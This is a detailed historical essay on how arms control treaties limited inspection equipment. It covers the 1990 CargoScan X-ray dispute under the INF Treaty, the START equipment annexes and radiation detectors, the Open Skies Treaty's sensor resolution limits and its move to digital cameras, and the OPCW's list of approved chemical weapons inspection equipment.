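The agreed X-ray image covered only the cylindrical part of an SS-25's second stage, which was 307 centimetres long, plus 25 centimetres at the end where the scan began and 7 at the other. Within that length it showed only two strips, along the top and bottom of the missile. Each strip ran from the outside of the canister to a line 69.5 centimetres from the missile's centre, which left out a band 139 centimetres wide. The Americans could see where the motor casing began to curve at each end, and so work out the size of the stage, but they could not see the middle of the motor.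 Each pixel corresponded to 7.2 millimetres, so the image was about 470 pixels long.

Soviet staff had several ways to enforce these limits. They marked the railcar to show where the beam should start and stop, and they could shield the rest of the missile. They also fixed radiation sensors to the outside of the car, and both sides read them afterwards. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, then scan again. The Americans could not switch the scanner on, even for a test, without telling the Soviets, who could measure the beam with their own instruments. If the scanner broke down and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the Soviets or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault.

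The Soviets had a matching right at Magna, but agreed not to install a scanner there as long as their inspectors could look at the rocket stages directly. Either side could end that arrangement. The Memorandum capped the performance of any Soviet scanner by specifying a resolution "not better than 10.0 millimeters". CargoScan's 7.2 millimetres was a "nominal" figure, with no stated limit on improvement. The Soviets would also have had to describe in advance how their scanner stored and reviewed data, and give the Americans enough information to confirm that it had no functions unrelated to the inspections.

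### The dispute of March 1990

CargoScan was late. According to the inspection agency's history, Soviet officials had not yet approved its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures in June 1989. The modules were in place by mid-November, and technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, after the Memorandum was signed. American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

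In late February Soviet officials raised objections about its magnetic tape storage, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered them point by point, citing the treaty and the Memorandum, but the Soviets disagreed with his reading. Justin Lifflander (2015), one of the American inspectors, later wrote in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times) that the Soviets worried about how the powerful X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and which design details the image might reveal.

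On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviets refused because they had not agreed that the scanner was ready. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into an inspection building in the American compound, where it stayed under constant watch while the two governments talked. Lifflander recalls that the Soviet guards laid their weapons on the floor and that people threw a foam football to pass the time. The delay meant the factory owed its customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, fines for late delivery. The Soviets half-jokingly asked the Americans to contribute to the fines, which they put at $27,000.

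On 9 March Peterson asked the Soviets to open the canister. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. That evening the Soviets took the railcar away unscanned. Two more railcars carrying missiles left the same day after manual inspection, also unscanned and over American objections.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, although Lifflander writes that Washington classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look for the United States and Lev Kokurin for the Soviet Union. They spent five days on the procedures and technical questions and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns. According to the agency's history, CargoScan could still do everything the Memorandum allowed after the changes. The system was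 scanning railcars by the end of March.

### Was the tape a new function?

The Americans had the better textual argument. The Memorandum required that images be "permanently stored at the portal", and it listed this separately from the two paper copies that both sides would sign. The rule about erasing stray images also made sense only if the scanner had a memory. Keeping the images had a good practical purpose too, because a government that suspected a hidden SS-20 would want its own specialists to study them.

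The Soviets could point to gaps in the Memorandum. Its entry for CargoScan lists equipment for processing and displaying data but none for recording, while the entry for a possible Soviet scanner at Magna includes recording. The American list names two magnetic tape drives by make and model, but they belong to the inspectors' control room, and no provision connects them to the X-ray machine. The Memorandum also left open whether the stored "image" meant the picture on the screen or the detector readings behind it, and who would hold the tapes.

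The negotiators had therefore agreed that the image could be stored, but not how the Americans could store it or what they could do with it later. The later use mattered more, because a tape allows more analysis than a signed paper print of what both sides saw on the day. Analysts with a tape can enhance the image and compare it with hundreds of others, and if the tape holds the detector readings, they may find details that never appeared on the screen. The agency's history gives the Soviet objection only as "magnetic tape storage", so we cannot be sure that this was the worry, but it would fit Lifflander's account of Soviet concern about design details.

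An entry along these lines would have settled most of the argument:

> CargoScan may record one copy of each image on magnetic tape, at the resolution shown on the screen. The parties shall jointly seal the tape and keep it at the portal, and neither may copy it. The inspectors shall erase all other readings once both parties have signed the paper prints.

The Soviets would still have needed a way to check the erasure, which is much harder to observe than a seal. But the entry specifies the medium, limits the detail, sets the location and prohibits later copies. The document is detailed enough to specify the make of the inspectors' camera tripods, and this entry would have taken only a few more lines.

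Better wording about tape might not have prevented the crisis, because the Memorandum did not specify who would decide that the scanner was ready. It gave the parties three months after installation to test two kinds of radiation sensor for checking the beam's boundaries, and on 1 March that period had not ended. They also had to agree, when the scanner was installed, on criteria for judging whether it was working properly. The Soviets could reasonably have argued that the scanner was not finished while any of these procedures was incomplete. The four-hour rule applied if the scanner broke, but there was no rule for a dispute over approving a working one. The CORRTEX protocol, signed three months later, included a fallback for disputed changes.

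The Memorandum required the inspecting party to remove a device from the country if it was established that the device "can perform, or does perform" functions unconnected with the treaty's inspections. The inspected party therefore did not have to catch anyone misusing the device. Applied literally, however, the rule would have required the removal of the ordinary IBM and Zenith computers in the American control room, because they could run any program their owners chose. The parties must have interpreted the rule more loosely, which made it less useful for settling disputes over particular equipment, such as a tape drive.

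### Lists that count the batteries

In July 1991 the two governments signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range missiles and bombers. Its negotiators had followed the factory inspections closely, and they wrote detailed equipment lists. The US State Department's text of Annex 8, *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, lists one flashlight with a spare bulb, one magnetic compass and one pocket calculator with spare batteries for each American inspector. An American team could bring ten plumb bobs and eight packs of film to an ordinary inspection, while a Soviet team could bring four plumb bobs and two packs.

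The detail lets an escort at an airport check a suitcase against a sheet of paper without having to judge what an unfamiliar object might do. Quantities can also roughly limit what inspectors do, since a team with two packs of film cannot photograph everything. Because the annex has a separate list for each kind of inspection, the negotiators could adjust the equipment to the sensitivity of the place. For example, the ordinary lists include cameras, but the lists for inspections that counted the warheads on a missile do not.

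START described most items in general terms, such as "cameras with flash", where the INF Memorandum had named a Polaroid model. The equipment list for the Russian radiation detection set also became more general over time. One agreement by the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission listed two Casio FX-120 calculators, and after a later agreement the annex allowed one "calculator" of any make. With a model number, the inspected party knows exactly what to expect, but the entry becomes a problem when the manufacturer discontinues that model. A general description stays usable for longer and allows for improved products.

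A list of objects is a good substitute for a list of functions only when each object does one thing, as a plumb bob does. START's list for factory monitoring, in the US State Department's text of Annex 9, *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal*, also includes personal computers and, as a separate item, "Software for personal (micro)computers". The annex specifies the number of spare batteries but does not describe the software, so the treaty did not limit the programs on the inspectors' computers.

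Annex 9 dealt with storage more clearly than the INF Memorandum had. It lists tape drives among the American equipment, and a separate section on methods of use assigns inspectors to "Record and store video and sensor data". Negotiators may have learned this from CargoScan, though the sequence of events does not prove it. They left X-ray scanners out of the lists. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, imaging was only one of the extra procedures the parties might agree on if a monitored factory began to produce certain other large missiles.

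### Equipment from the inspected party

Under START, the inspected party supplied some of the inspectors' equipment, including the scales for weighing road vehicles at factory gates and the satellite navigation receivers that inspectors used to confirm they were at the missile silo they had asked to see. Supplying the equipment removes most of the inspected party's fear of hidden functions, because it knows what the equipment contains, but the inspecting party then has to worry about false readings.

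The joint commission later agreed on a way to deal with that worry for the receivers. Near the airport where inspectors arrived, the two sides chose four reference points, at least two kilometres apart, and measured each with two receivers from each side. On later visits, the escorts brought the host's receivers to two of the four points, one chosen by each side. A receiver passed if its reading came within 12 seconds of arc (about 370 metres in latitude) of the agreed position. The inspectors' leader then sealed two working receivers in a case. The escort carried the case to the silo, and an inspector chose which receiver to use.

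The test is persuasive because a navigation receiver does something simple and the inspectors can check its readings at places whose positions they already know. The test would be harder to apply to a device whose correct output nobody knows in advance. It also did not rule out a receiver that worked correctly near the airport and gave false readings at the silo, although the host would have had to build one that detected where it was. If the seal was broken or the readings did not match, the inspectors only noted this in their report and continued.

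Another worry was that inspectors might send out more than inspection data. The monitors at a factory could send data home over two dedicated telephone lines or by satellite, but only unencrypted, so that the host could read it. They could use their own handheld radios near the fence, but the radios had to be unable to work on any frequency except the agreed one, and the escorts could check them at any time. START required that a fax machine used in the first survey of a site be kept in storage that nobody could open without both parties present, and the host could examine each page before it was sent.

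### A detector with one question

The INF Treaty had already allowed a radiation detector at missile bases. The Soviets planned to convert some SS-20 bases to the SS-25, and the Americans feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. An SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so the neutron patterns outside their canisters differed. According to another chapter of the agency's history, *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American inspectors took benchmark measurements of both types in the summer of 1989. At later inspections they compared each canister with the SS-25 benchmark. If any reading differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The method required measuring real warheads, and the Memorandum called for readings at 57 or more points beneath each benchmark missile, so the Americans inevitably learned something about the radiation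 from permitted weapons.

START's detector had a narrower use. Under Annex 8, the parties used it "to demonstrate that objects declared to be non-nuclear are non-nuclear". If a host said that an object on a missile or bomber was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it for neutrons. If the host was telling the truth, the reading would be close to the natural background and would contain no information about any weapon. A high reading would reveal something only about an object that the host had falsely declared. START could therefore show the raw readings openly, whereas designers of later warhead measurement devices tried to hide them.

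Inspectors first checked that the detector worked, using a small radioactive source that emitted about 3,000 neutrons a second, and then moved the source at least three metres away. They then took two background measurements, which could differ by up to 30 percent of the average, according to another agreement of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The counting time for each measurement was 150 seconds for the American detector and either 150 or 1,000 seconds for the Soviet one.

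Counting time affects how well the detector can tell a weak source from the background. Neutrons arrive at random, so if the detector records r neutrons a second for t seconds, the typical relative error is

error = 1/√(rt)

Suppose the background is one neutron every two seconds. In 150 seconds the detector counts about 75, give or take 12 percent. In 1,000 seconds it counts about 500, give or take 4.5 percent. The longer count is about 2.6 times as precise with the same hardware, so a list that named the detector but not the counting time would not have determined how precisely it could measure. Even with a long count, a weapon without plutonium is harder to detect, because highly enriched uranium emits few neutrons.

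START's Annex 15, *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, required the inspecting party to give the inspected party one of each item, except the radioactive source, for purchase or examination before the first use. Sandia National Laboratories later built new detectors for New START, the successor treaty of 2010. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reported that American inspectors had recently used them in Russia for the first time. Like the earlier equipment, the new detectors measured neutrons to confirm that objects were non-nuclear. This suggests that monitoring equipment can be modernized without broadening its purpose, at least when the purpose is this simple.

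### "Other equipment, as agreed by the Parties"

The American list for factory monitoring in Annex 8 includes flashlights, measuring tapes and "Other equipment as agreed by the Parties." Annex 9 repeats that phrase eight times, with small variations, for the portal, the road exits, the perimeter and the operations centre, on both the American and the Soviet lists. The lists for short visits have no such entry. The difference makes sense, because monitors who live at a factory for years will need things that nobody foresaw, while a visiting team can manage for a day with what it brought.

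The INF Treaty had contained a similar phrase, and the parties used it in the Memorandum to add flashlights, flashlight batteries and magnetic compasses. Without it, they would have had to amend the treaty to add this equipment.

The opening also lets either side veto an addition, but it sets no test for additions that both accept. The entry does not require a new device to do a job that the annex already describes or to stay within the performance of the equipment around it, and it does not say at what level the parties must agree. Officials may approve a sensor because a railcar is waiting and the sensor seems a small matter, and later officials may cite it as a precedent. The result would be function creep in Koops's sense. Consent protects the inspected party only if the people who give it understand what the device can do and are able to refuse.

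The INF Memorandum had a narrower rule for replacements. During maintenance or repair, the inspecting party could substitute a different item if both sides agreed at the time that it had a similar purpose and similar characteristics. The parties could still dispute what counted as "similar", but the rule gave the inspected party grounds to accept a new tape drive of the same capacity and refuse one that held a hundred times as much. START could have applied the same idea to additions by requiring each new item to serve one of the uses listed in Annex 9, though some of those uses are open-ended. For example, the American equipment for detecting vehicles at the gate may include wire loops in the road, infrared beams, switches on the gates "or other sensors".

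## Sensor limits in the Open Skies Treaty and the move from film to digital

NATO countries and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, eight months after START. It eventually had 34 parties, many without spy satellites. The treaty lets each party fly unarmed aircraft over any part of another's territory, photograph what is in the open, and share the pictures. Its sensor list has no entry for "other sensors".

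Inspectors used START's radiation detector to answer a single question. Open Skies was meant to create general openness about military forces, so no single question could separate necessary from collateral information. Its negotiators instead limited the resolution of the aircraft's sensors.

### A closed list

Article IV of the *Treaty on Open Skies*, in the text published by Likumi.lv, allows four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each. Ground resolution is roughly the smallest gap at which two objects on the ground still look separate.

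| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Optical panoramic and framing cameras | 30 cm | One panoramic camera, one vertical and two oblique framing cameras |
| Video cameras with real-time display | 30 cm | None in Article IV |
| Infrared line scanner, which maps heat | 50 cm | One device |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | One unit, covering a strip up to 25 km wide on one side at a time |

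Every sensor must also be commercially available to all parties, so a suspicious government can buy the same model and study it. The aircraft may not collect, process, retransmit or record any other electronic signals, or carry equipment for doing so, except equipment that the aircraft and the agreed sensors need. These exceptions avoid the problem that ordinary computers posed under the INF Memorandum's broader ban, but someone still has to check that permitted equipment, such as a cockpit radio, has no prohibited function.

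The treaty requires each sensor to have a cover or another device that stops it from working. People can remove or operate these only from outside the aircraft. The inspected party checks the covers when the aircraft arrives and again before it leaves, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way to or from the agreed flight, and nobody has to trust any electronics.

The Soviet military still feared that foreign aircraft would carry hidden sensors. According to Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, it consented because the inspected party gained the right to supply the aircraft itself. The Americans and others then insisted that such an aircraft carry every permitted sensor at the full permitted performance. The list of permitted sensors therefore set both a minimum and a maximum for the host's aircraft, although the host's radar could have a resolution as coarse as six metres.

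The Western states wanted a large and varied set of sensors, while the Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar with a resolution of 10 metres. In August 1990 the US and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that the system should work in all weather, which required radar. The final radar resolution of three metres was still too coarse to detect individual vehicles reliably, so the flights relied mainly on the cameras.

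Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, explains that the parties set the camera limit so that analysts could identify military vehicles and aircraft but not details such as a tank's antenna. Hartwig Spitzer, a physicist in Hamburg, advised the German foreign ministry on the treaty and later observed its sensor working group. The treaty also prohibits sending images from the aircraft in flight, and the inspecting party receives them at least a day later, so they are of little use in guiding an immediate attack.

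### Turning 30 centimetres into a flying height

The treaty defines resolution as the minimum distance between two objects at which an observer can tell them apart. In June 1992, three months after the treaty was signed, its Consultative Commission adopted a different definition for testing cameras. Technicians lay out a target of black bars on a white background and photograph it from the air. The resolution is the width of one black bar in the finest group whose bars an analyst can still see separately. Photographic specialists usually count the bar plus the white gap beside it, so 30 centimetres under the Commission's definition is about 60 in their terms.

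Dunay and colleagues write that many participants were disappointed. The figure in Article IV had not changed, but the sharpest permitted pictures were only about half as sharp as these participants had expected. A different test could just as easily have relaxed the limit without an amendment to the treaty.

A camera sees finer detail when it flies lower. The parties therefore approve a minimum height for each combination of camera, lens, film and filter, using at least five pictures of the target:

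H = average of [Hᵢ × (30/Lᵢ) × (0.4/Kᵢ)^0.45]

Here Hᵢ is the aircraft's height when a given picture was taken, Lᵢ is the picture's measured resolution in centimetres, and Kᵢ is its contrast between black and white. The first fraction raises the minimum height if the camera resolves detail finer than 30 centimetres. The second corrects for contrast, because haze makes the camera's resolution look worse than it is. If an aircraft passes at 1,500 metres and analysts can resolve bars 27 centimetres wide at a contrast of 0.36, that picture gives a minimum height of about 1,750 metres.

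For film, ten inspectors from different countries examined the negatives through a magnifier. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest readings and averaged the other eight. The method was imprecise because each pair of bars was about 11 percent narrower than the one before and the weather affected the result. In practice, the parties tolerated anything from 25 to 35 centimetres. At one trial, a German target and a French target gave minimum heights that differed by 20 percent because their bars had different spacing.

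These tests were part of certification, the treaty's term for jointly approving an aircraft and its sensors. Up to 40 foreign experts could spend a week examining the aircraft and watching it fly over the target. A party that wanted to replace or add a sensor had to give 90 days' notice and have the new sensor certified. On later missions, the inspected party's monitors flew with the crew and checked the aircraft's height, which is easier to verify than software that limits an instrument's output.

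### From film to "video"

The treaty originally required black-and-white film for its photographic cameras. Digital cameras were later allowed under the video camera category. Russia had objected to a general category of "electro-optical sensors", and the Western states accepted "video cameras" instead because, as Dunay and colleagues put it, this "kept the door open" for electro-optical sensors later.

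By 2005 the parties were still using camera technology from the 1960s, and their sensor working group had been inactive for more than seven years. Meanwhile, manufacturers had begun to sell large digital mapping cameras, and film was disappearing. Kodak had stopped offering two of the three films it made for Open Skies, according to the *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the treaty's meetings in Vienna. If the parties had kept strictly to the old equipment, the flights would eventually have become impossible.

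The working group began considering digital cameras seriously in 2006 and 2007. In 2008 it invited seven manufacturers to present their products, and an American team flew several digital sensors over a test target at a US Air Force base. In 2009 experts practised reading digital images together, and in May 2010 the commission adopted new rules for the video category. The rules allowed blue, green, red and near-infrared channels, as well as black and white.

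According to Spitzer's *Open Skies in Turbulence* (2011), it took four years of discussion and tests to overcome mainly Russian reservations about moving from film to digital sensors. The American chairman of the working group promoted the change as "faster, cheaper, better". A few years later, the American and Russian governments had reversed their positions.

Russia presented its first digital system for certification in 2013. A small Moscow company had built it from forty small cameras, with sensor chips and lenses from the consumer market. In *Cooperative transparency* (2019), Spitzer writes that the US administration took eight months to sign the certification document, because some of its agencies were suspicious of what the camera could collect. The system's first mission was in July 2014.

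In April 2014, a month after Russia annexed Crimea, The Washington Times (2014) reported that the House Armed Services Committee had moved to block funding for certification of upgraded Russian sensors. Greg Delawie, who handled the treaty at the State Department, later described the dispute inside the government in an interview in Jensen (2020), *Keeping the Skies Open*. He said some of the objections from other agencies were reasonable and others were "specious", meant to overwhelm policymakers with technical language. He had to learn a good deal about digital photography to tell them apart.

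On 22 February 2016 Russia applied to use digital cameras on the Tu-154, a long-range aircraft that could fly over the United States. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee on 2 March that digital techniques allowed Russia to get "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure", as Brookings' *The Case for Open Skies* reports. The Pentagon was itself moving to digital cameras, and in February had awarded a $37 million contract for a digital system for its own Open Skies aircraft.

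Russia's application succeeded in June. Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights* quotes a Russian official saying that experts from 22 states had confirmed the system's compliance after about 300 flight and ground tests over three years. Russia announced this as the first approval of digital cameras for any party, which is hard to reconcile with Spitzer's account of missions in 2014.

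The last dispute concerned a new aircraft, the Tu-214. On 11 September 2018 the United States refused to sign its certification, alone among the 23 countries that took part, and gave no reason. Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, recounts what followed. On 18 September a senior State Department official told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The next day Washington said it would sign, and it did so on 24 September. (Spitzer gives the date as 26 September.)

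Russia had already certified the same set of cameras on the Tu-154, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet*. A new airframe could still have had new hiding places, so further checks had some justification. But the other 22 delegations had signed, and the United States never explained what its experts needed to resolve.

### The same ceiling, but more information

Supporters of the change said that digital cameras added nothing important. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) stated that modernisation "does not introduce additional capabilities". This was true of sharpness, because the minimum flight heights limited digital cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, the same as film. Spitzer reports that this equivalence finally won the argument inside the US government.

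A digital sensor can record more than black-and-white film at the same resolution. At 30 centimetres, a square kilometre contains about 11 million picture elements. Film records one brightness value for each, while a four-channel digital system can record four. The channels overlap a good deal, so the digital image does not contain four times as much information. But near-infrared light distinguishes living plants from dead or dying ones, which can expose camouflage made from cut branches, a new military use that requires no increase in resolution. According to the Stimson Center, the main American concern was that Russian flights could carry a digital sensor. That sensor had four channels of this kind.

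The argument about easier processing is harder to judge. Dunay and colleagues described in 2004 how a computer could compare two pictures of the same place and mark what had changed. Analysts could also use the method on scanned film, though it worked better with several colours. Shadows and seasonal changes in vegetation caused false alarms. Software has since improved, which supports Stewart's worry, but intelligence agencies can also use the better software on any film they have kept and can scan.

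Copying became much easier with digital sensors. The working group's 2010 report put the cost of recording media at less than a thousandth of the earlier figure, and parties could exchange a mission's pictures on a DVD. But Spitzer expected processing to take several days on the American system, which had to combine images from many cameras, whereas technicians could usually develop film overnight.

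Stewart's claim about critical infrastructure was probably too strong. Film at the same resolution already showed power stations and bridges, and by the late 2010s the best commercial satellites also offered 30-centimetre pictures. Military opinion was divided. Congress was told that Open Skies flights did not significantly affect US Strategic Command, FAS (2015) reported. Early the next year the command's chief, Admiral Cecil Haney, wrote that the treaty had become a "critical component" of Russian intelligence collection, according to Talking Points Memo. Neither statement came with public evidence of what digital pictures had revealed that film could not.

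Film manufacturers' decisions made some change necessary, but not the addition of near-infrared. Because Article IV does not limit the number of colour channels, the parties had no simple way to accept a digital replacement for black-and-white film while treating the extra channels as a separate request. They approved both together in 2010.

Digital equipment also gave inspectors more components to trust. They could judge a film camera largely by looking at a negative, but a digital camera added storage devices and the software that assembles the pictures. In response, the parties sealed the storage devices after each flight for the journey to a processing station. Experts from both sides then watched the processing, checked the copies, erased the raw data and verified the erasure. Every party also received documentation of the software. This procedure covers the points that the INF negotiators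 had left open for CargoScan's tapes.

### Every party has a veto

The Consultative Commission decides by consensus, and every delegation that attends a new aircraft's certification must sign off on it. These rules considerably slowed the move to digital cameras. About eight years passed between the start of serious work and the first mission with a digital camera. The parties tested equipment and practised with it together during that period. Some of that time was well spent, since Russia, which had been the main doubter, became the first to use the new camera.

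The consensus rule also lets any member state block more ambitious additions to the list. In 2011 the American physicist Sidney Drell and his colleague Christopher Stubbs proposed higher-resolution cameras, laser imaging, and devices to sample gases and particles in the air, which could help find secret nuclear or chemical weapons work. Article IV allows the commission to consider new sensor categories and better performance. But Spitzer wrote that Russia regarded the 30-centimetre limit as "enshrined" in the treaty, and Russia's opposition was enough to keep the limit in place.

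A veto over an unrelated issue can hold up decisions about equipment. Cyprus had applied to join the treaty in 2002, and Turkey, which does not recognise its government, had blocked the application. From January 2011 Turkey refused to approve any agenda that mentioned the application, and Greece refused to approve any that left it out. This largely paralysed the commission until July 2012. In October 2011 it did settle the next year's flights and extend some existing certification rules, but it could not take other decisions about cameras during the dispute, although nobody involved had objected to a camera.

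Georgia caused a longer interruption in flights when it refused to accept a Russian flight over its territory in 2018. Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia as independent states, and the dispute kept the parties from agreeing on the overall distribution of flights. Although Article III says that a state's previous allocation continues if the parties cannot agree on its flights within three weeks, no party flew a treaty mission that year.

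The harm from a veto depends on what happens while the parties disagree. The American refusal of the Tu-214 did little immediate damage because Russia could have kept using its older certified aircraft if the refusal had continued. The 1990 test ban protocol had a similar fallback for CORRTEX equipment, and it also required the inspected party to give written reasons for a rejection. Such a rule would have made Washington state a technical objection that others could test, though it would not have prevented the refusal.

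States can also use the veto against functions already on the list. Infrared scanners and radar had been in Article IV since 1992, but as of 2010 no party had certified either, and they could not be used without agreed test procedures. In 2018 the US Congress barred spending on US participation in votes to approve infrared or radar sensors unless the president certified that Russia was complying fully with the treaty. Germany was then preparing an aircraft with a heat-sensing camera. Spitzer explained in 2019 that the camera could not be certified until the commission agreed on a new procedure, because the old one, for line scanners, had lapsed.

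### The withdrawals

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty and did so that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo objected to Russian restrictions on where aircraft could fly. He cited limits on flights over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and along the border with Georgia's breakaway regions, as well as Russia's refusal of a flight over a military exercise in 2019. He also accused Russia of using Open Skies images to help it target infrastructure with precision weapons, an objection similar to Stewart's in 2016.

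Equipment was therefore at most a secondary reason. The United States had already approved the Russian digital cameras, and its public case did not depend on their exceeding the 30-centimetre resolution limit. The condition of its own two aircraft, which dated from the 1960s, may also have mattered. Delawie recalled that some officials had long thought the money for the treaty would be better spent elsewhere.

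Russia began its own withdrawal in January 2021 and left that December. It had asked the remaining parties to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States and that Russian aircraft could still fly over American bases in Europe. It said it had not received adequate assurances.

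## Equipment lists kept by international organisations, 1997 to 2026

Under Open Skies, each government brought its own cameras, and the other governments decided whether to accept them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) holds the equipment. The convention bans its members from making or keeping chemical weapons. Every member is subject to inspection by the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, which works for all of them and visits their declared weapons sites and chemical plants. This arrangement comes close to Coe and Vaynman's trusted third party, although the members did not trust the Secretariat enough to let it choose its instruments alone.

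The convention requires the Secretariat to prepare and update a list of approved equipment. The Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat, approves the list. A 41-member Executive Council supervises the organisation between the Conference's sessions.

### The bargain of May 1997

*Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kelle, 1997) describes the list of inspection equipment as the most prominent issue left unsettled when the Conference first met. Without a list, inspected states could have rejected any equipment, so the inspectors needed one as much as the states did. China and India first wanted separate lists for different types of inspection, as START had. They dropped that demand, but India still blocked the single list because it wanted everything on it to be commercially available to all members.

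On the last day India accepted a substitute. Every member would have the right to examine the equipment before inspectors brought it in, and could refuse any item it had been denied the chance to examine. Under procedures that the OPCW's members adopted in 1997, inspectors arrive with documents that describe each item and explain how the Secretariat calibrated and approved it. The inspected state checks each item against its description, "to the satisfaction of the inspected State Party", and may also exclude any item that does not match or lacks its papers.

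Neither right lets a state refuse an approved item simply because it dislikes the item. But a state can restrict how inspectors use an item at a particular plant, to protect confidential information or for safety. If the restriction is for safety, the inspectors should work with the state to find another procedure that still achieves the inspection's goals.

The Conference adopted the list on 23 May 1997. A correction issued the same day, the OPCW's *List of Approved Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (1997), deleted personal chemical dosimeters, which measure the wearer's exposure, because they had no approved specifications.

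### Sun hats and satellite trackers

After seventeen months the inspectors wanted more equipment, and the OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998) proposed 19 new items and revisions to ten existing entries. Many of the requests were modest. Inspectors had no approved rain clothing or sun hats. They wanted duct tape to seal the gap between gloves and protective suits, and a miner's lamp to leave their hands free. An air compressor would let them refill breathing cylinders on site instead of shipping full ones as dangerous goods.

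Four other items were meant to save money, particularly at plants that destroyed chemical weapons:

- closed-circuit cameras, with recordings kept for a month or longer;
- trackers that reported an object's position to within 25 metres and could send encrypted data by satellite to headquarters, with optional sensors for movement, vibration and opened doors;
- a photographic system that built a three-dimensional model of a plant and automatically marked what had changed since the last visit;
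- a monitor that detected whether anything was flowing through a pipe.

The flow monitor's only reading was on or off, but the specification also required it to store the date and time of every start and stop. A few months of these records could serve as a production log, showing how long a plant's runs took and when it stood idle.

The Secretariat also asked that the contents of the chemists' sampling and preparation kits be "regarded as indicative only", because better procedures might require different tools. It wanted the camera system to be expandable "with minimal engineering expense". Both requests made practical sense and would have let the equipment grow without another decision.

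### Thirteen years, six new entries

The hat, tape, lamp and compressor were submitted to the Executive Council in a paper of 8 April 1999. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) records that none of the four was approved on that occasion. The Conference adopted them with the rest of the revised list on 30 November 2010, more than eleven and a half years later.

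In November 2006 the Council approved one roll of duct tape for the sampling kit, but according to the 2010 list, tape "still needs to be approved" for use on protective suits. Miner's lamps had been in the sampling kit since 1997. In 1998 the Secretariat proposed removing them from the kit while asking for the same lamp as safety equipment, and they appear in both places on the 2010 list. The members were thus approving uses as well as objects, which is a safeguard against function creep, although these examples involved only minor items.

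Neither document explains the delay. One plausible cause is that the 1998 request put sun hats in the same package as satellite trackers, so a state that objected to the trackers had a reason to hold up the package.

The 2010 list has 93 entries, with notes giving reasons for changes since 1997. According to the notes, six entries are new: the four old requests, a temperature logger and a hand-held satellite telephone. If the other 87 entries date from 1997, the list grew by about half a percent a year, far more slowly than the software projects that Jones studied. The notes cover only entries that remain, so they give no count of removals, but they do show that ultraviolet-protective glasses and ordinary safety glasses were merged into a single entry.

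Counting entries understates the growth. The sampling kit is one entry, but 22 lines in its table of contents are marked as approved by the Council between 2004 and 2008, and only some of these replaced similar older tools. A chlorine detector was added to the existing entry for equipment that measures hydrogen in munitions and containers. But some entries describe equipment that the inspectors did not have. The kit for investigating alleged chemical attacks was "still under development" when the Conference approved it, and the Secretariat still did not own one in 2016.

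None of the four money-saving monitoring devices is among the 93 entries. The new entries were for the inspectors' safety and logistics and added very little surveillance, which is the outcome an inspected party would want. Limiting the list this way also meant long delays for harmless items and some useful ones. In 1998 the Secretariat argued that digital cameras would protect secrets better than film in contaminated areas, because film had to be developed afterwards, but the Council did not approve a digital version of the instant camera until October 2008.

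### Who may change what

New entries went to the Conference. The OPCW's *Item Recommended for Inclusion on the List of Approved Equipment* (2004) added only the temperature logger. Its entry is a good model because it states both the function and its purpose. The logger records the temperature around medical kits and sample containers so that inspectors know whether heat or cold has spoiled them. It must be able to store 8,640 readings, one every five minutes for 30 days.

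The Executive Council made six decisions on revisions to specifications between March 2004 and July 2009. In 2008 a review conference asked for an overhaul of the whole list, so that members could adjust it "promptly as items become obsolete". The Secretariat consulted its scientific advisers, circulated a draft, incorporated comments from states and sent the result through the Council to the Conference. This process took about two and a half years.

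The equipment list is a Conference decision and not part of the treaty text. For the treaty's annexes, which contain the lists of controlled chemicals and the inspection rules, Article XV of the convention provides a special procedure for administrative or technical changes:

1. A member sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
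3. If the Council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If a member objects, the Conference decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

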